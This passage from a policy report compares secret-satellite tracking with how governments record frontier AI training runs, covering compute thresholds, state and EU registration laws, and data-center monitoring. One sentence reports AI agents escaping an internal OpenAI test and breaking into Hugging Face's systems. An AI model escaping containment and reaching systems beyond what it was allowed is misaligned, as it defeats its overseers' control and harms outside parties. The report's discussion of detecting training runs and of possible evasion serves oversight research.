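Amateur observers were finding secret satellites long before Graves. They typically measure a satellite's position against the background stars at a precise time, pool their observations, and fit an orbit to them. They have tracked the X-37B, a small, unmanned American military shuttle whose orbit is withheld. Ted Molczan, one of the best-known observers, also documented the unannounced re-entries over Spain and Mongolia.

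Amateurs are sometimes the first to tell the public about a danger. In 2009, a failed American early-warning satellite called DSP 23 was drifting through the geostationary belt and came close to some expensive commercial satellites. The military published nothing about the failure, but the informal amateur network See-Sat and the Russian-organized telescope network ISON revealed it, according to Breaking Defense's *Intel Community’s Secrecy Culture Frustrates DoD Sat Safety Effort* (2019).

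Companies with tracking sensors also see secret satellites but have mostly kept quiet about them. The former analyst heard from people who worked with these companies that they track classified American satellites and act as though they don't know what the satellites are. Most of the companies are based in the United States or allied countries and have close ties to the US government, so they publish information only on Chinese and Russian satellites, according to Ars Technica's *The military’s squad of satellite trackers is now routinely going on alert*. Nothing stops a Chinese company from publishing information on American satellites.

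Russia has tracked the American GSSAP satellites, which inspect other satellites in geostationary orbit. Data from ISON, a Russian-run telescope network, showed that they came within 10 km of five Russian satellites between 2016 and mid-2018. The United States was still withholding the GSSAP satellites' orbits in 2019.

### The release of withheld orbits

In October 2018 General John Hyten, the head of US Strategic Command, signed a policy to release basic orbital data on many national security satellites. He had discussed the idea the year before with the heads of Air Force Space Command and the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs American spy satellites. A Defense Department source told Breaking Defense that people at the NRO and elsewhere "started breathing into bags like never before".

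The sources disagree about how many orbits the military released. According to ExecutiveGov, a military official said the military had declassified element sets for at least 500 objects. By August 2019 a spokesman, Major Cody Chiles, put the number at more than 700. But Kelso, who checks the military's data at CelesTrak, found that the military had originally marked just over 900 objects as having no data available and had published element sets for only about 200 of them. It had removed the mark from almost 200 more without publishing their orbits, and he was still waiting for the remaining 500.

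The military may have been counting something else. Chiles mentioned the height, period and tilt of each orbit, which the catalog can list even when no element set is available. Those numbers describe the orbit but not where on it the object is. Kelso's count matters more for safety because a satellite operator needs to know where the object will be at a particular time.

The newly released orbits included those of missile-warning and military communications satellites. Brian Weeden of the Secure World Foundation called the release "long-overdue" and said that withholding the orbits had never hidden these satellites from Russia or China, because they were large and several transmitted strong radio signals.

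The NRO was less willing to change. Critics complained most that it refused to release the orbits of other people's satellites that had shared a rocket with one of its signals-intelligence satellites. Some of these were student cubesats 10 cm across, which are already hard to track and fly in the most crowded part of space. The NRO didn't respond to questions about this. The military had also begun releasing the past orbits of old spy satellites, which helped outside trackers see whether a satellite was still operating, but it stopped without explanation.

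The critics accept some secrecy. The former analyst would keep the orbits of low-flying photographic satellites secret, even though he assumes that every capable rival tracks them, because rivals may lose one for a few days after it changes its orbit. This is a better argument than the 2007 editorial's worry about Iran and North Korea, because both countries could have read the amateurs' orbits online. Secrecy is probably most useful for working satellites that change orbit often. It is least useful for debris and spent rocket stages, which can't manoeuvre, so an outsider's measurement of their orbits stays roughly right until drag changes them.

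Chiles replied that the military was committed to sharing data for safety, was introducing the policy gradually, and was always looking for more data to release. Bird had offered a better defence years earlier. He explained that the military screens active satellites against secret objects too, so an operator doesn't need the secret orbits to get a warning. This helps the operators it warns, but not a company that calculates close approaches from the public catalog, or people living beneath a re-entering rocket stage.

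The release didn't lead to a lasting fall in the number of hidden objects. At least 200 of Kelso's 900 had already fallen out of orbit, leaving about 700 in space, close to the 701 that CelesTrak counted in May 2026. CelesTrak's November total, in the earlier table of tracked and lost objects, was higher only because it included more active satellites.

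## What do governments already record about frontier training runs?

The US military compiles a catalog of orbits and then decides which ones to publish. No government is known to have a comparable list of AI training runs. Laws in Europe, China and the United States require companies to report that they develop large models, or that a particular model exists, and regulators depend almost entirely on these reports.

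Of the measures in the table, only President Biden's revoked executive order asked directly about training runs and the computers that perform them.

| Measure | Thing recorded | Trigger | What companies file, when and with whom | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked 2025) | Training run and computing site | Plans to train a model with more than 10^26 operations, or possession of a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second | Training plans, security measures, test results, and each cluster's location and power, to the Commerce Department on a continuing basis | Nothing |
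| EU AI Act | Model | Training compute above 10^25 FLOP | Notice to the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model meets or will meet the threshold | A list of models, with no deadline for the first version |
| China's generative AI measures | Model, as part of a public service | Offering the public a service that could influence opinion | Safety assessment and algorithm details, to the Cyberspace Administration of China before launch | Names of services and companies |
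| California SB 53 | Developer, and model on release | A model above 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Summaries of risks from internal use, to the Office of Emergency Services, usually every three months | Safety frameworks, and a report on each new frontier model |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Developer | A model above 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | Identity, addresses, owners and contacts, to a new state office by 1 January 2027 and then every two years | A list of developers that have filed, plus documents like California's |
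| Illinois SB 315 (from 2027) | Developer | Developing frontier models | Duties similar to California's, plus independent audits | Similar to California |

### The order that asked about runs

Under Biden's order, companies that were training or planning to train a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the Commerce Department their plans, who held the model's trained parameters, how they protected those parameters from theft, and how the model performed in safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 operations.

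The other duty applied to anyone who owned or acquired a large computing cluster. They had to report its location and total computing power if its machines sat in one data center, had fast connections between them, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in about 12 days. A real training run might achieve 40% of the theoretical speed and take about a month. A cluster half as large could do the same run in about two months, and its owner wouldn't have had to report the cluster, though the company doing the training would still have had to report the run.

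In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed to collect this information every quarter. Companies would have listed the large training runs and cluster purchases they planned for the next six months. This would effectively have been a confidential registry of training runs, and officials could have compared the two lists, since a large run needs a large cluster. But the department hadn't finished the rule when Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. California and New York both still use the order's compute threshold.

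### Europe and China list models

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers reserve chips well before they start a large run, so they will often know in advance, and the notice may be due while the model is still in training. This is the closest measure now in force to a record of training runs, although each entry covers a model rather than a run.

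The developer has to show that the model meets the threshold, and may argue for an exception. It must also document the compute, training time and energy it used, and give these details to EU officials if they ask, but the Commission doesn't routinely collect them all.

The Commission can also classify a model without a notification from its developer, for instance after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. Its list can therefore work like the satellite catalog, except that the Commission has no equivalent of radar and depends on someone telling it about the model. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. It sets no date for the first list, which is about as loose as the UN treaty's "as soon as practicable". Unlike the treaty, the Act has penalties. A developer that breaks these rules can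 face a fine of 3% of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, set no compute threshold. A company has to file if it offers the public a service that could shape opinion or mobilize people, which covers most chatbots. The company submits a safety assessment and details of its algorithm to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The regulator publishes the names of the service and the company, and had registered 302 services by the end of 2024.

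That list is longer than any American or European list of frontier models is likely to be for some time, but it would be a poor guide to training runs. The measures don't apply to models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China, which fits the system's main purpose of controlling what the public reads. The list therefore includes small models behind popular chatbots but can omit a very large run if the company keeps the model to itself.

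### California asks for documents

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the total includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other changes to an earlier model. Without this rule, a developer could stay below the threshold by splitting one long run into several short ones. A frontier developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

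Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks. They also send California's Office of Emergency Services an assessment of risks from using their models internally, every three months or on another schedule they give the office in writing, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). These assessments could alert officials to a model that the public hasn't heard of. All frontier developers must publish a transparency report by the time they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, according to the National Law Review.

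A company can therefore become a frontier developer on the day it starts a training run, but it doesn't have to tell the state that the run has started. The first report about a particular model may arrive months later and doesn't have to include the training compute. Officials have to take the developer's word on whether the law applies to it.

AB 1405, a California bill signed in 2026, sets up a state registry of AI auditors rather than of the systems they check.

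The other states have largely followed California. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the frameworks and transparency reports required by New York and California as identical. Illinois's SB 315 imposes similar duties and also requires independent audits, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three states' laws together as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

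None of this applies to the companies that own the computers, unless they also develop models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* contrasts the California and New York laws with SB 1047, an earlier, failed California bill that would have put duties on computing providers and auditors as well as developers.

### New York registers developers

New York comes closest to having a registry. Its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. She signed the amendments in March 2026. The law created an Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) inside the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. DIGIT opened a registration portal on 10 November 2026,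 and large frontier developers have until 1 January 2027 to use it, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports.

Under section 1428, which the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) sets out in full, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model "in whole or in part" in the state without a current disclosure statement. This covers a company that trains its models in Texas and sells them in Manhattan, but it might not cover one that trains and uses a model entirely in other states.

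The statement has to give:

- every name under which the developer does business
- its main address and the address of each office in New York
- its significant owners
- three people whom officials can contact, in order

A significant owner of a privately held company is anyone who holds at least 5% of it, and the company must also name anyone who held that much in the previous five years. For a publicly traded company, the threshold is 50%. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, listed its shares in November 2026, so it may now have no significant owners to name.

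Satellite operators have struggled to reach each other, which shows why the contacts in these filings are useful. New York will know whom to call at every company that files, with two more people to try if the first doesn't answer. DIGIT must also publish a list of the developers that have filed, but the list will leave out the contact details, so developers won't be able to use it to reach each other in an emergency.

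Developers renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or "ownership of the frontier model is transferred". The last condition is odd because the items listed in the section don't include the developer's models. If one company sold a model to another, DIGIT would have no record of the model to update unless it had asked for one separately.

It probably could ask. The section also requires the statement to contain "all the information required by the office", and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the regulator's rulemaking powers as broad. DIGIT might therefore be able to add a list of models, or of training runs in progress, without a new law. A developer could object that the legislature had already specified what belongs in the statement, and a court might have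 to decide.

A developer that doesn't file, or doesn't correct false information, risks a civil penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company the duty covers. The developer would also owe its unpaid share of the office's costs. The larger fines in news reports, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, are for other failures that the attorney general can take to court, such as not submitting required reports or making misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company that wanted to hide could easily afford the daily penalty, but big companies will probably register anyway, because it costs them little and being absent from a public list would be embarrassing.

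The department divides the system's costs among the registered developers, so the registry doesn't depend on an annual budget vote as TraCSS does. But there may be only a few companies to share the costs, and each has a reason to complain if the office becomes expensive.

*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that New York send confidential safety reports to other states through a platform that financial regulators already use. Each state would then not have to build its own secure system, but the reports would still come from the developers.

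### Why the laws count operations

Lawmakers would presumably prefer to select models by how dangerous they are, but nobody can measure that until the model exists and somebody has tested it. A developer can estimate training compute much earlier. For the main part of training, a common approximation is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the training compute, N is the number of model parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. This gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the EU threshold but less than half the American one. Developers choose N and D, at least roughly, before training starts.

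Compute also costs money, so a threshold leaves out most small developers without anyone having to examine them. Suppose a chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour. A run of 10^25 operations then costs about $14 million, which few universities could pay, and one of 10^26 costs about $140 million.

These are good reasons to use compute as a first filter, provided that it still picks out the right models. The best evidence so far that a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs no longer does comes from Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic. On 4 December 2026 he disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had been trained with less compute than that, some with much less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The models below the threshold included some that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. He added that outsiders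 had generally overestimated how much compute Anthropic used.

McCandlish attributes many recent gains to better algorithms and expects AI systems to speed up the search for further improvements. If he is right, the most capable models could keep improving even if training runs don't get much larger. In July, a group of AI agents escaped from an internal test at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. McCandlish claims that relying on the 10^26 threshold left this incident outside regulation. It isn't obvious how he knows what compute was involved, because he acknowledges that Anthropic can't see other developers' training data. His figures for Anthropic's own models are much stronger evidence.

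A company that has trained even one model above the threshold remains a frontier developer, so Anthropic would probably still have to register in New York. But the required transparency reports cover only frontier models, so a developer could release a very capable model below the threshold without publishing one. A company efficient enough never to cross the threshold wouldn't have to register.

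California's legislature expected something like this when it warned in SB 53 (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk. The law therefore requires the Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department must favour definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that other people can verify. Definitions based on compute are simple and easy to apply before training, but they are hard to verify because the major laboratories keep their figures secret. The department stopped accepting public comments for the first review on 1 June, six months before McCandlish's disclosure.

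Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold to 10^25 for large developers. This would match the EU's threshold, and McCandlish thinks it would affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. In October, David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objected to a draft federal bill that has the same threshold and that he said Anthropic had written. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he thinks the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley and hurt startups.

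Sacks has a point about thresholds based on compute alone, since plenty of startups can raise $14 million and the price of a given amount of compute tends to fall. A revenue test like those in California and New York would exempt most of these startups, at least until they grew. But it would also exempt a rich company that had trained a dangerous model and hadn't sold anything yet.

### How many entries would there be?

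A registry of developers would be short. When the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reporting in 2024, it estimated that no more than 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters. New York's list may be about as long, because its revenue test excludes some companies and the growth in training since 2024 has probably added others.

A registry of models would be longer. By June 2025 the research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models that it believed had used over 10^25 FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that the total will reach between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028, with between 45 and 148 models above 10^26 (both ranges are 90% confidence intervals). It also forecasts that each year will add more models than the year before. Epoch AI separately projected about ten models above 10^26 by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030.

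Nobody outside the companies can properly check these forecasts for 2026, because most developers don't publish their training compute. McCandlish's disclosure allows a partial check. Most of the leading Claude models released in 2026 were not above 10^26, which suggests that outside counts of models above that threshold are too high, at least for one of the most important developers. There could still be ten or more such models overall, since other companies may train less efficiently and use more compute.

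It is weaker evidence about the count at 10^25. Many Claude models that fall below the American threshold are probably above the European one, though McCandlish didn't give exact figures. If the forecasters overestimated compute across the whole industry, some models would drop out of this count too.

A threshold could also rise as the largest training runs grow. Kumar and Manning found that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest run so far would catch a median of 14 to 16 new models a year. This would keep the workload steady, but developers would need to know the size of the largest run to tell whether the rule applied to them. Somebody would have to publish that number, and the developer of that run would probably object.

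The number of training runs could be higher or lower than the number of models. Companies abandon some runs and keep the results of others private, so a count of announced models misses both. But a company can also make several models from one large run by fine-tuning the result in different ways. California's rule counts the original run's compute toward each of these models, so a registry that treated each one as a new training run would count the same 10^26 operations several times.

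All these estimates point to hundreds of entries in the next few years, compared with about 35,000 catalogued objects in orbit. A small staff could read every filing and call the developer about anything that looked wrong.

### Proposals for more

The federal order now in force, Executive Order 14409, provides for voluntary model testing. Third Way would make that testing compulsory. A White House body called the SI Force has also given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors.

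Congress is considering three bills that would go further. The oldest is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), introduced by Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat). In August, another Democrat, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to take up the bill in September and add rules on containing models after the Hugging Face incident (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). On 19 November, Trahan outlined a revised version that would set a national minimum standard for AI law and treat AI systems that develop their own successors as a new kind of catastrophic risk (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*). Obernolte hasn't formally signed on to the revised version.

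The other two are Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the three in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to have advanced models evaluated, and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. MONITOR would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford say would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. If they are right, developers have less freedom to opt out of the voluntary scheme than its written terms suggest.

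The SAFE draft would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before any deployment, even internal. It would also allow limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the inputs to AI development. Most of its provisions wouldn't take effect for 18 months, which the comparison argues is too slow.

California may act sooner. On 18 November the state published recommendations for compulsory safety standards, emergency shutdown powers, and authority to cap the use of AI to build more powerful AI. Independent testers would examine models at every stage, including training, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the 2023 proposal for a national registry, was one of four outside experts who advised on the report. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to start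 working with the legislature on the recommendations in January. Compulsory testing during training would require someone outside the company to know that a run was under way, which SB 53 doesn't ensure.

New York legislators introduced a second RAISE Act, S10731, at the end of October. It would cover companies that develop frontier models and have spent more than $1 billion on them over three years, according to StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). The spending test is meant to include well-funded developers that haven't released a product and can escape the present law because they have little revenue. If the bill still defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, it would not address capable models trained with fewer.

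Covered developers would report every quarter on how much of their AI research they had automated, including whether they were using models to speed up the development of later ones. These reports would describe a company's research as a whole, so they could reveal rapid progress even if no single training run was large. State-licensed examiners would assess the developers' safety practices.

The bill would also let DIGIT limit the computing resources that a developer uses for training and automated research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risk. To enforce such a limit, DIGIT would need to know how much compute the developer was using and for what, so New York would have to start collecting the information about training that its current registration form leaves out.

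## Can outsiders see a training run as a radar sees a satellite?

New York and other regulators rely on developers for nearly all their information about training compute, but outsiders can find out some of it. Anyone with a few hundred dollars can buy a satellite image of a large data center and see the equipment that powers and cools it. Researchers can estimate how many chips are inside from the data center's power and from records of who bought which chips. But they can't tell what the chips are computing without access to the site, the hardware or the company's records.

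Outsiders can see only a building where a training run might be happening, whereas radar detects the satellite itself, which is the object the catalog lists. A satellite's owner also can't conceal it inside a building.

### What photographs from above show

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* looks at how much ordinary satellite photographs can reveal. An analyst searches for equipment that other big buildings lack. A data hall usually has rows of backup generators, an electrical substation and cooling machinery with large fans, while a warehouse of the same size has loading bays around its edges. Most of the data hall's equipment is recognizable when each pixel covers 50 cm of ground or less. The free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have ten-metre pixels, which are enough to show when builders clear the land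 and put up the walls.

The study covers two sites. At Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, Khazna was building a 100 MW data center and announced on 21 April 2025 that the "steel structures" were complete. An image from 3 April shows that the builders hadn't finished laying the foundations, and part of the foundations was still bare in late August. Khazna may have meant something narrower by the phrase. But in October 2024 it had promised a working site by the third quarter of 2025, and six months later it promised only an initial phase by December 2026, a timetable that fits the images much better.

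The other site is Colossus, xAI's data center in Memphis, Tennessee. The company had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs taken from an aeroplane in the spring of 2025 showed 35. After local people complained, xAI began removing the extra ones, and a satellite image from October showed 12. Outside observation did what a registry would want here, since somebody compared the company's paperwork with the physical site and the company changed its behaviour. This check worked because turbines stand outdoors and the permits specified how many were allowed, but no photograph could have settled a dispute over how much compute xAI had used to train a model.

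Both sites were already publicly known. The study's author doubts that analysts could reliably find data centers from images alone, because many look like any other industrial building. Images also become less informative once a site is finished. During construction they can show where the rows of computers will go, but afterwards the roof hides the interior, and the cars outside show only that staff have come to work. Thermal images might help an analyst tell a busy data hall from an idle one, since a satellite that SatVu launched in March 2026 can distinguish heat sources about 3.5 m across. But chips give off heat whatever they are computing, so heat alone may not show that a hall is being used to train a model.

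### From cooling fans to chips

Epoch AI runs the most detailed public effort to track these sites. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) announced the effort, which then covered 13 American data centers with about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity. A year later, Epoch AI was tracking 96 data centers with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of power for computing equipment. On 3 December 2026, it estimated its coverage at 46% of global capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

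Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its staff get from a photograph to a number of chips. Computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the cooling equipment has to be roughly in proportion to the computers' power. Staff count the cooling units in an image and estimate what each can handle from the number and size of its fans, using the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. Then they calculate:

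IT power = (capacity per cooling unit × number of units) / cooling overhead

Number of chips = IT power / (power per chip × equipment overhead)

IT power is the power available to the computing equipment. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lights and power supplies. The equipment overhead allows for processors, memory and networking around the AI chips, and is often about 1.74. A chip rated at 1 kW therefore needs about 1.74 kW, and a site with 100 MW of IT power can run about 57,000 such chips.

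The first calculation can be very accurate. Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each at a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The water flow stated in a permit implies about 212 MW. Epoch AI generally expects less accuracy than this, and thinks 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. It has also made bigger mistakes. It once mistook the condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got 1.5 GW, which was implausible for a building of that size. Some Amazon data centers that can hold tens of thousands of chips have no obvious cooling fans outside.

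Estimating chips from power adds another error, because staff usually don't know which chips are inside. They infer the type from what the owner had been buying, and assume that chips start work about three months after their sale. Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, has the most IT power of any that Epoch AI tracks, at 1,037 MW, with computing capacity equal to about 818,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Colossus 2, the successor to the Memphis site, has less power, at 946 MW, but the equivalent of 1,112,000 H100s. It gets almost 50% more computing out of each megawatt, so an outsider who knew a site's exact power but guessed the wrong chip could still badly misjudge its compute.

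Outsiders may not know who is using a data center. AI developers rent much of their computing capacity, and the contracts are often secret. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, the entry for Google's site in that city, lists Google as the chips' owner and Google DeepMind as their user, but marks the user as "speculative". A satellite's owner is usually easier to identify, because the satellite was launched from a known place on a known date.

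### What one site could have trained

Suppose an outsider has worked out that a site contains 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, and that a training run would achieve 40% of that speed. Together the chips perform 4 × 10^19 useful operations per second. They reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in about three days and the American states' threshold of 10^26 in about 29 days. In 90 days they perform about 3 × 10^26 operations.

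This is what the site could do if its owner devoted all of it to one model. The owner has other choices:

| Use of the site for 90 days | Compute per model | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Train one model | 3.1 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| Train ten models of equal size | 3.1 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Train forty models of equal size | 7.8 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Answer users' requests | None | No | No |

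A satellite image would look much the same in all four cases. Outside observation can therefore put an upper limit on the compute of any run at the site, but it can't identify a run or show that one took place. That limit is still useful for ruling out developers with too little compute. A developer with access to only 1,000 of these chips couldn't train a model above either threshold in 90 days, so a regulator could leave it alone.

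For the biggest developers, the ceiling is too high to be much use. Colossus 2 could reach 10^26 operations in about 32 hours if its chips ran at 40% of their theoretical speed for 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format that developers often use in training. A company with such a site could finish a run above the American threshold in a weekend, and nobody looking at photographs could tell whether or how often it had done so.

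The ceiling also depends on how efficiently the developer uses its chips. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, puts typical utilization in language-model training between 20% and 60%. At those rates, the 100,000-chip site could perform between 1.6 × 10^26 and 4.7 × 10^26 operations in 90 days.

### Checking what developers declare, and finding what they don't

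Erben and colleagues distinguish checking the compute a developer has declared from checking that no developer has left out a run. Satellite trackers do both with the same sensors. For training runs, the two checks need different evidence, and finding undeclared runs is much harder because the regulator doesn't know where to look.

The simplest way to check a developer's declared compute is to have the developer calculate it twice, once from its hardware records and once from the size of the model and its training data. Honest estimates usually agree to within a factor of two, and Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence that the developer had broken the rules. Regulators could derive a third estimate from electricity use, and the EU can already demand the information for this. But the developer supplies all the data behind these estimates, and one willing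 to lie about the total could presumably invent inputs to match.

Cloud companies could provide more independent evidence. For billing and maintenance, they already record how many chips a customer used, for how long, and how the chips were connected. This works less well when the developer owns its data centers or belongs to the same company as the cloud provider. The EU would also have trouble getting the records, since around 75% of data centers are outside Europe.

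To find undeclared runs, a regulator would have to know who has enough chips to carry one out. Cloud companies could verify the identity of large customers, as banks do to prevent money laundering. Chip sellers could report large sales, and regulators could keep a map of big clusters and their owners. The table summarizes the study's assessment of these and other methods.

| Method | Checks declared compute | Finds undeclared runs | How ready it is |
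|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing separate estimates | Yes | No | Feasible under existing EU powers, but vulnerable to fraud |
| Cloud companies' usage records | Yes | Not by itself | Technically feasible, legally difficult |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | No | Yes | Familiar from banking, but needs cooperation abroad |
| Map of large computing clusters | No | Yes | Partly possible from public information |
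| Inferring compute from a model's test scores | Yes | Yes | Possible in theory, for spot checks |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes | EU law already offers some |
| Monitoring built into chips | Yes | Yes | Technology not yet available |

The test-score method looks less promising than it did in 2025. Models trained with more compute tend to do better, so the method flags any model that scores far above what its declared compute would predict. But Anthropic's December disclosure showed that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's compute use. A regulator using this method would probably have suspected Anthropic of under-reporting when the company had simply become more efficient. The method might still catch gross fraud by a developer with ordinary techniques.

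No single method in the table can prove that there are no undeclared runs. Even the US military can't prove that it has found every satellite, but it can search the whole sky repeatedly and see whether anything new turns up. A map of clusters that covers about half the world's AI chips doesn't allow a search nearly that complete.

### Instruments inside the fence

More recent research concentrates on what inspectors could learn if they were allowed in. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, considered how rival states could check each other's use of thousands of chips over several months. They describe six largely independent sources of evidence:

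- security features built into the chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure something physical, such as power
- whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence agencies

Satellite images appear only as a supplement. The three sources that depend on people could be ready soonest, but nobody knows how well they would work, because that depends on how many employees know about a violation and how loyal they are. Baker and colleagues think all six could eventually provide meaningful evidence, but they expect that a determined state could get around the technical ones until engineers have done much more work on them.

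A power meter is the closest thing on this list to a radar. During training, thousands of chips typically calculate at the same time, then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so their power use rises and falls in a steady beat. In ordinary use, a model answers many people's requests at irregular moments, which produces no such beat. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes software designed to find the beat in readings from a single meter on a site's power supply. The beat drifts as chips overheat or networks slow down, and a search for one fixed frequency soon loses it, so the software uses a method from sonar that follows the most likely path of a drifting signal.

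In their simulations, the software detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of data when the operator didn't try to hide them. The meter had to take only two readings a second. The false-alarm rate was 1% for each five-minute period, which would mean about three false alarms a day at a site where the main workload wasn't training. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the results from a whole day, and got only three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days. They also found that an operator could sometimes evade detection, but doing so made training much less efficient.

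These results are good for such a simple instrument, but all the power data came from a mathematical model, which is a serious limitation. The model's description of training is based on published measurements, but the team developed its description of ordinary use themselves and haven't compared it with a real data center. Other equipment with a regular cycle can also set off the alarm. The meter doesn't measure the size of a run, so it couldn't distinguish a small run that the law doesn't cover from a large one that the developer should have declared.

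The signal is clearer closer to the chip. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, put a probe around the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and took ten million readings a second. From 930 five-second recordings, they could tell training from ordinary use and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that weren't in their classifier's training data. They tested real hardware, but only one chip, and an inspector would need to get inside the servers to install the probe. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) describes a classifier that uses measurements the hardware already produces. Its dataset includes 93 training programs, 59 of them disguised as something else, which makes it a harder test than one with only honest users. An inspector would have to trust that the operator hadn't tampered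 with the measurements.

All three methods require somebody's permission, or a law that makes permission unnecessary. The radar in the Marshall Islands can track a Chinese satellite without China's permission, but installing a power meter in a Chinese data center would require it. Once an inspector has installed a meter, it can take readings continuously, whereas a radar can track a satellite only while it is above the horizon.

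The methods also work only if training continues to look different from other work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that this may not last, because developers increasingly improve models by having them work through problems at length, which uses the chips much as answering customers does. An older example is AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Erben and colleagues estimate that it used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to choose each move and only about 10^11 to learn from it. More than 99% of the compute in that training run went into playing, so an instrument that looked only for the learning phase would have missed most of the computation.

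### What counts as one run?

Even an inspector with full access to a developer's records would need a rule for where a training run begins and ends. A few years ago this was fairly obvious. A developer used nearly all the compute to train a model on a huge quantity of text, and the rest to make it useful and polite. The later stages have since grown, and took about 20% of the compute for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. Some developers may also be moving towards models that they update continuously, in which case a training run would have no clear end.

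A run may also be spread across several sites, and developers are getting better at training models this way. That weakens the case for exempting small clusters from monitoring, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers because such clusters can't support a large run. A run divided among five data centers would look from outside like five smaller jobs, and inspectors at each site might conclude that nothing there was large enough to report.

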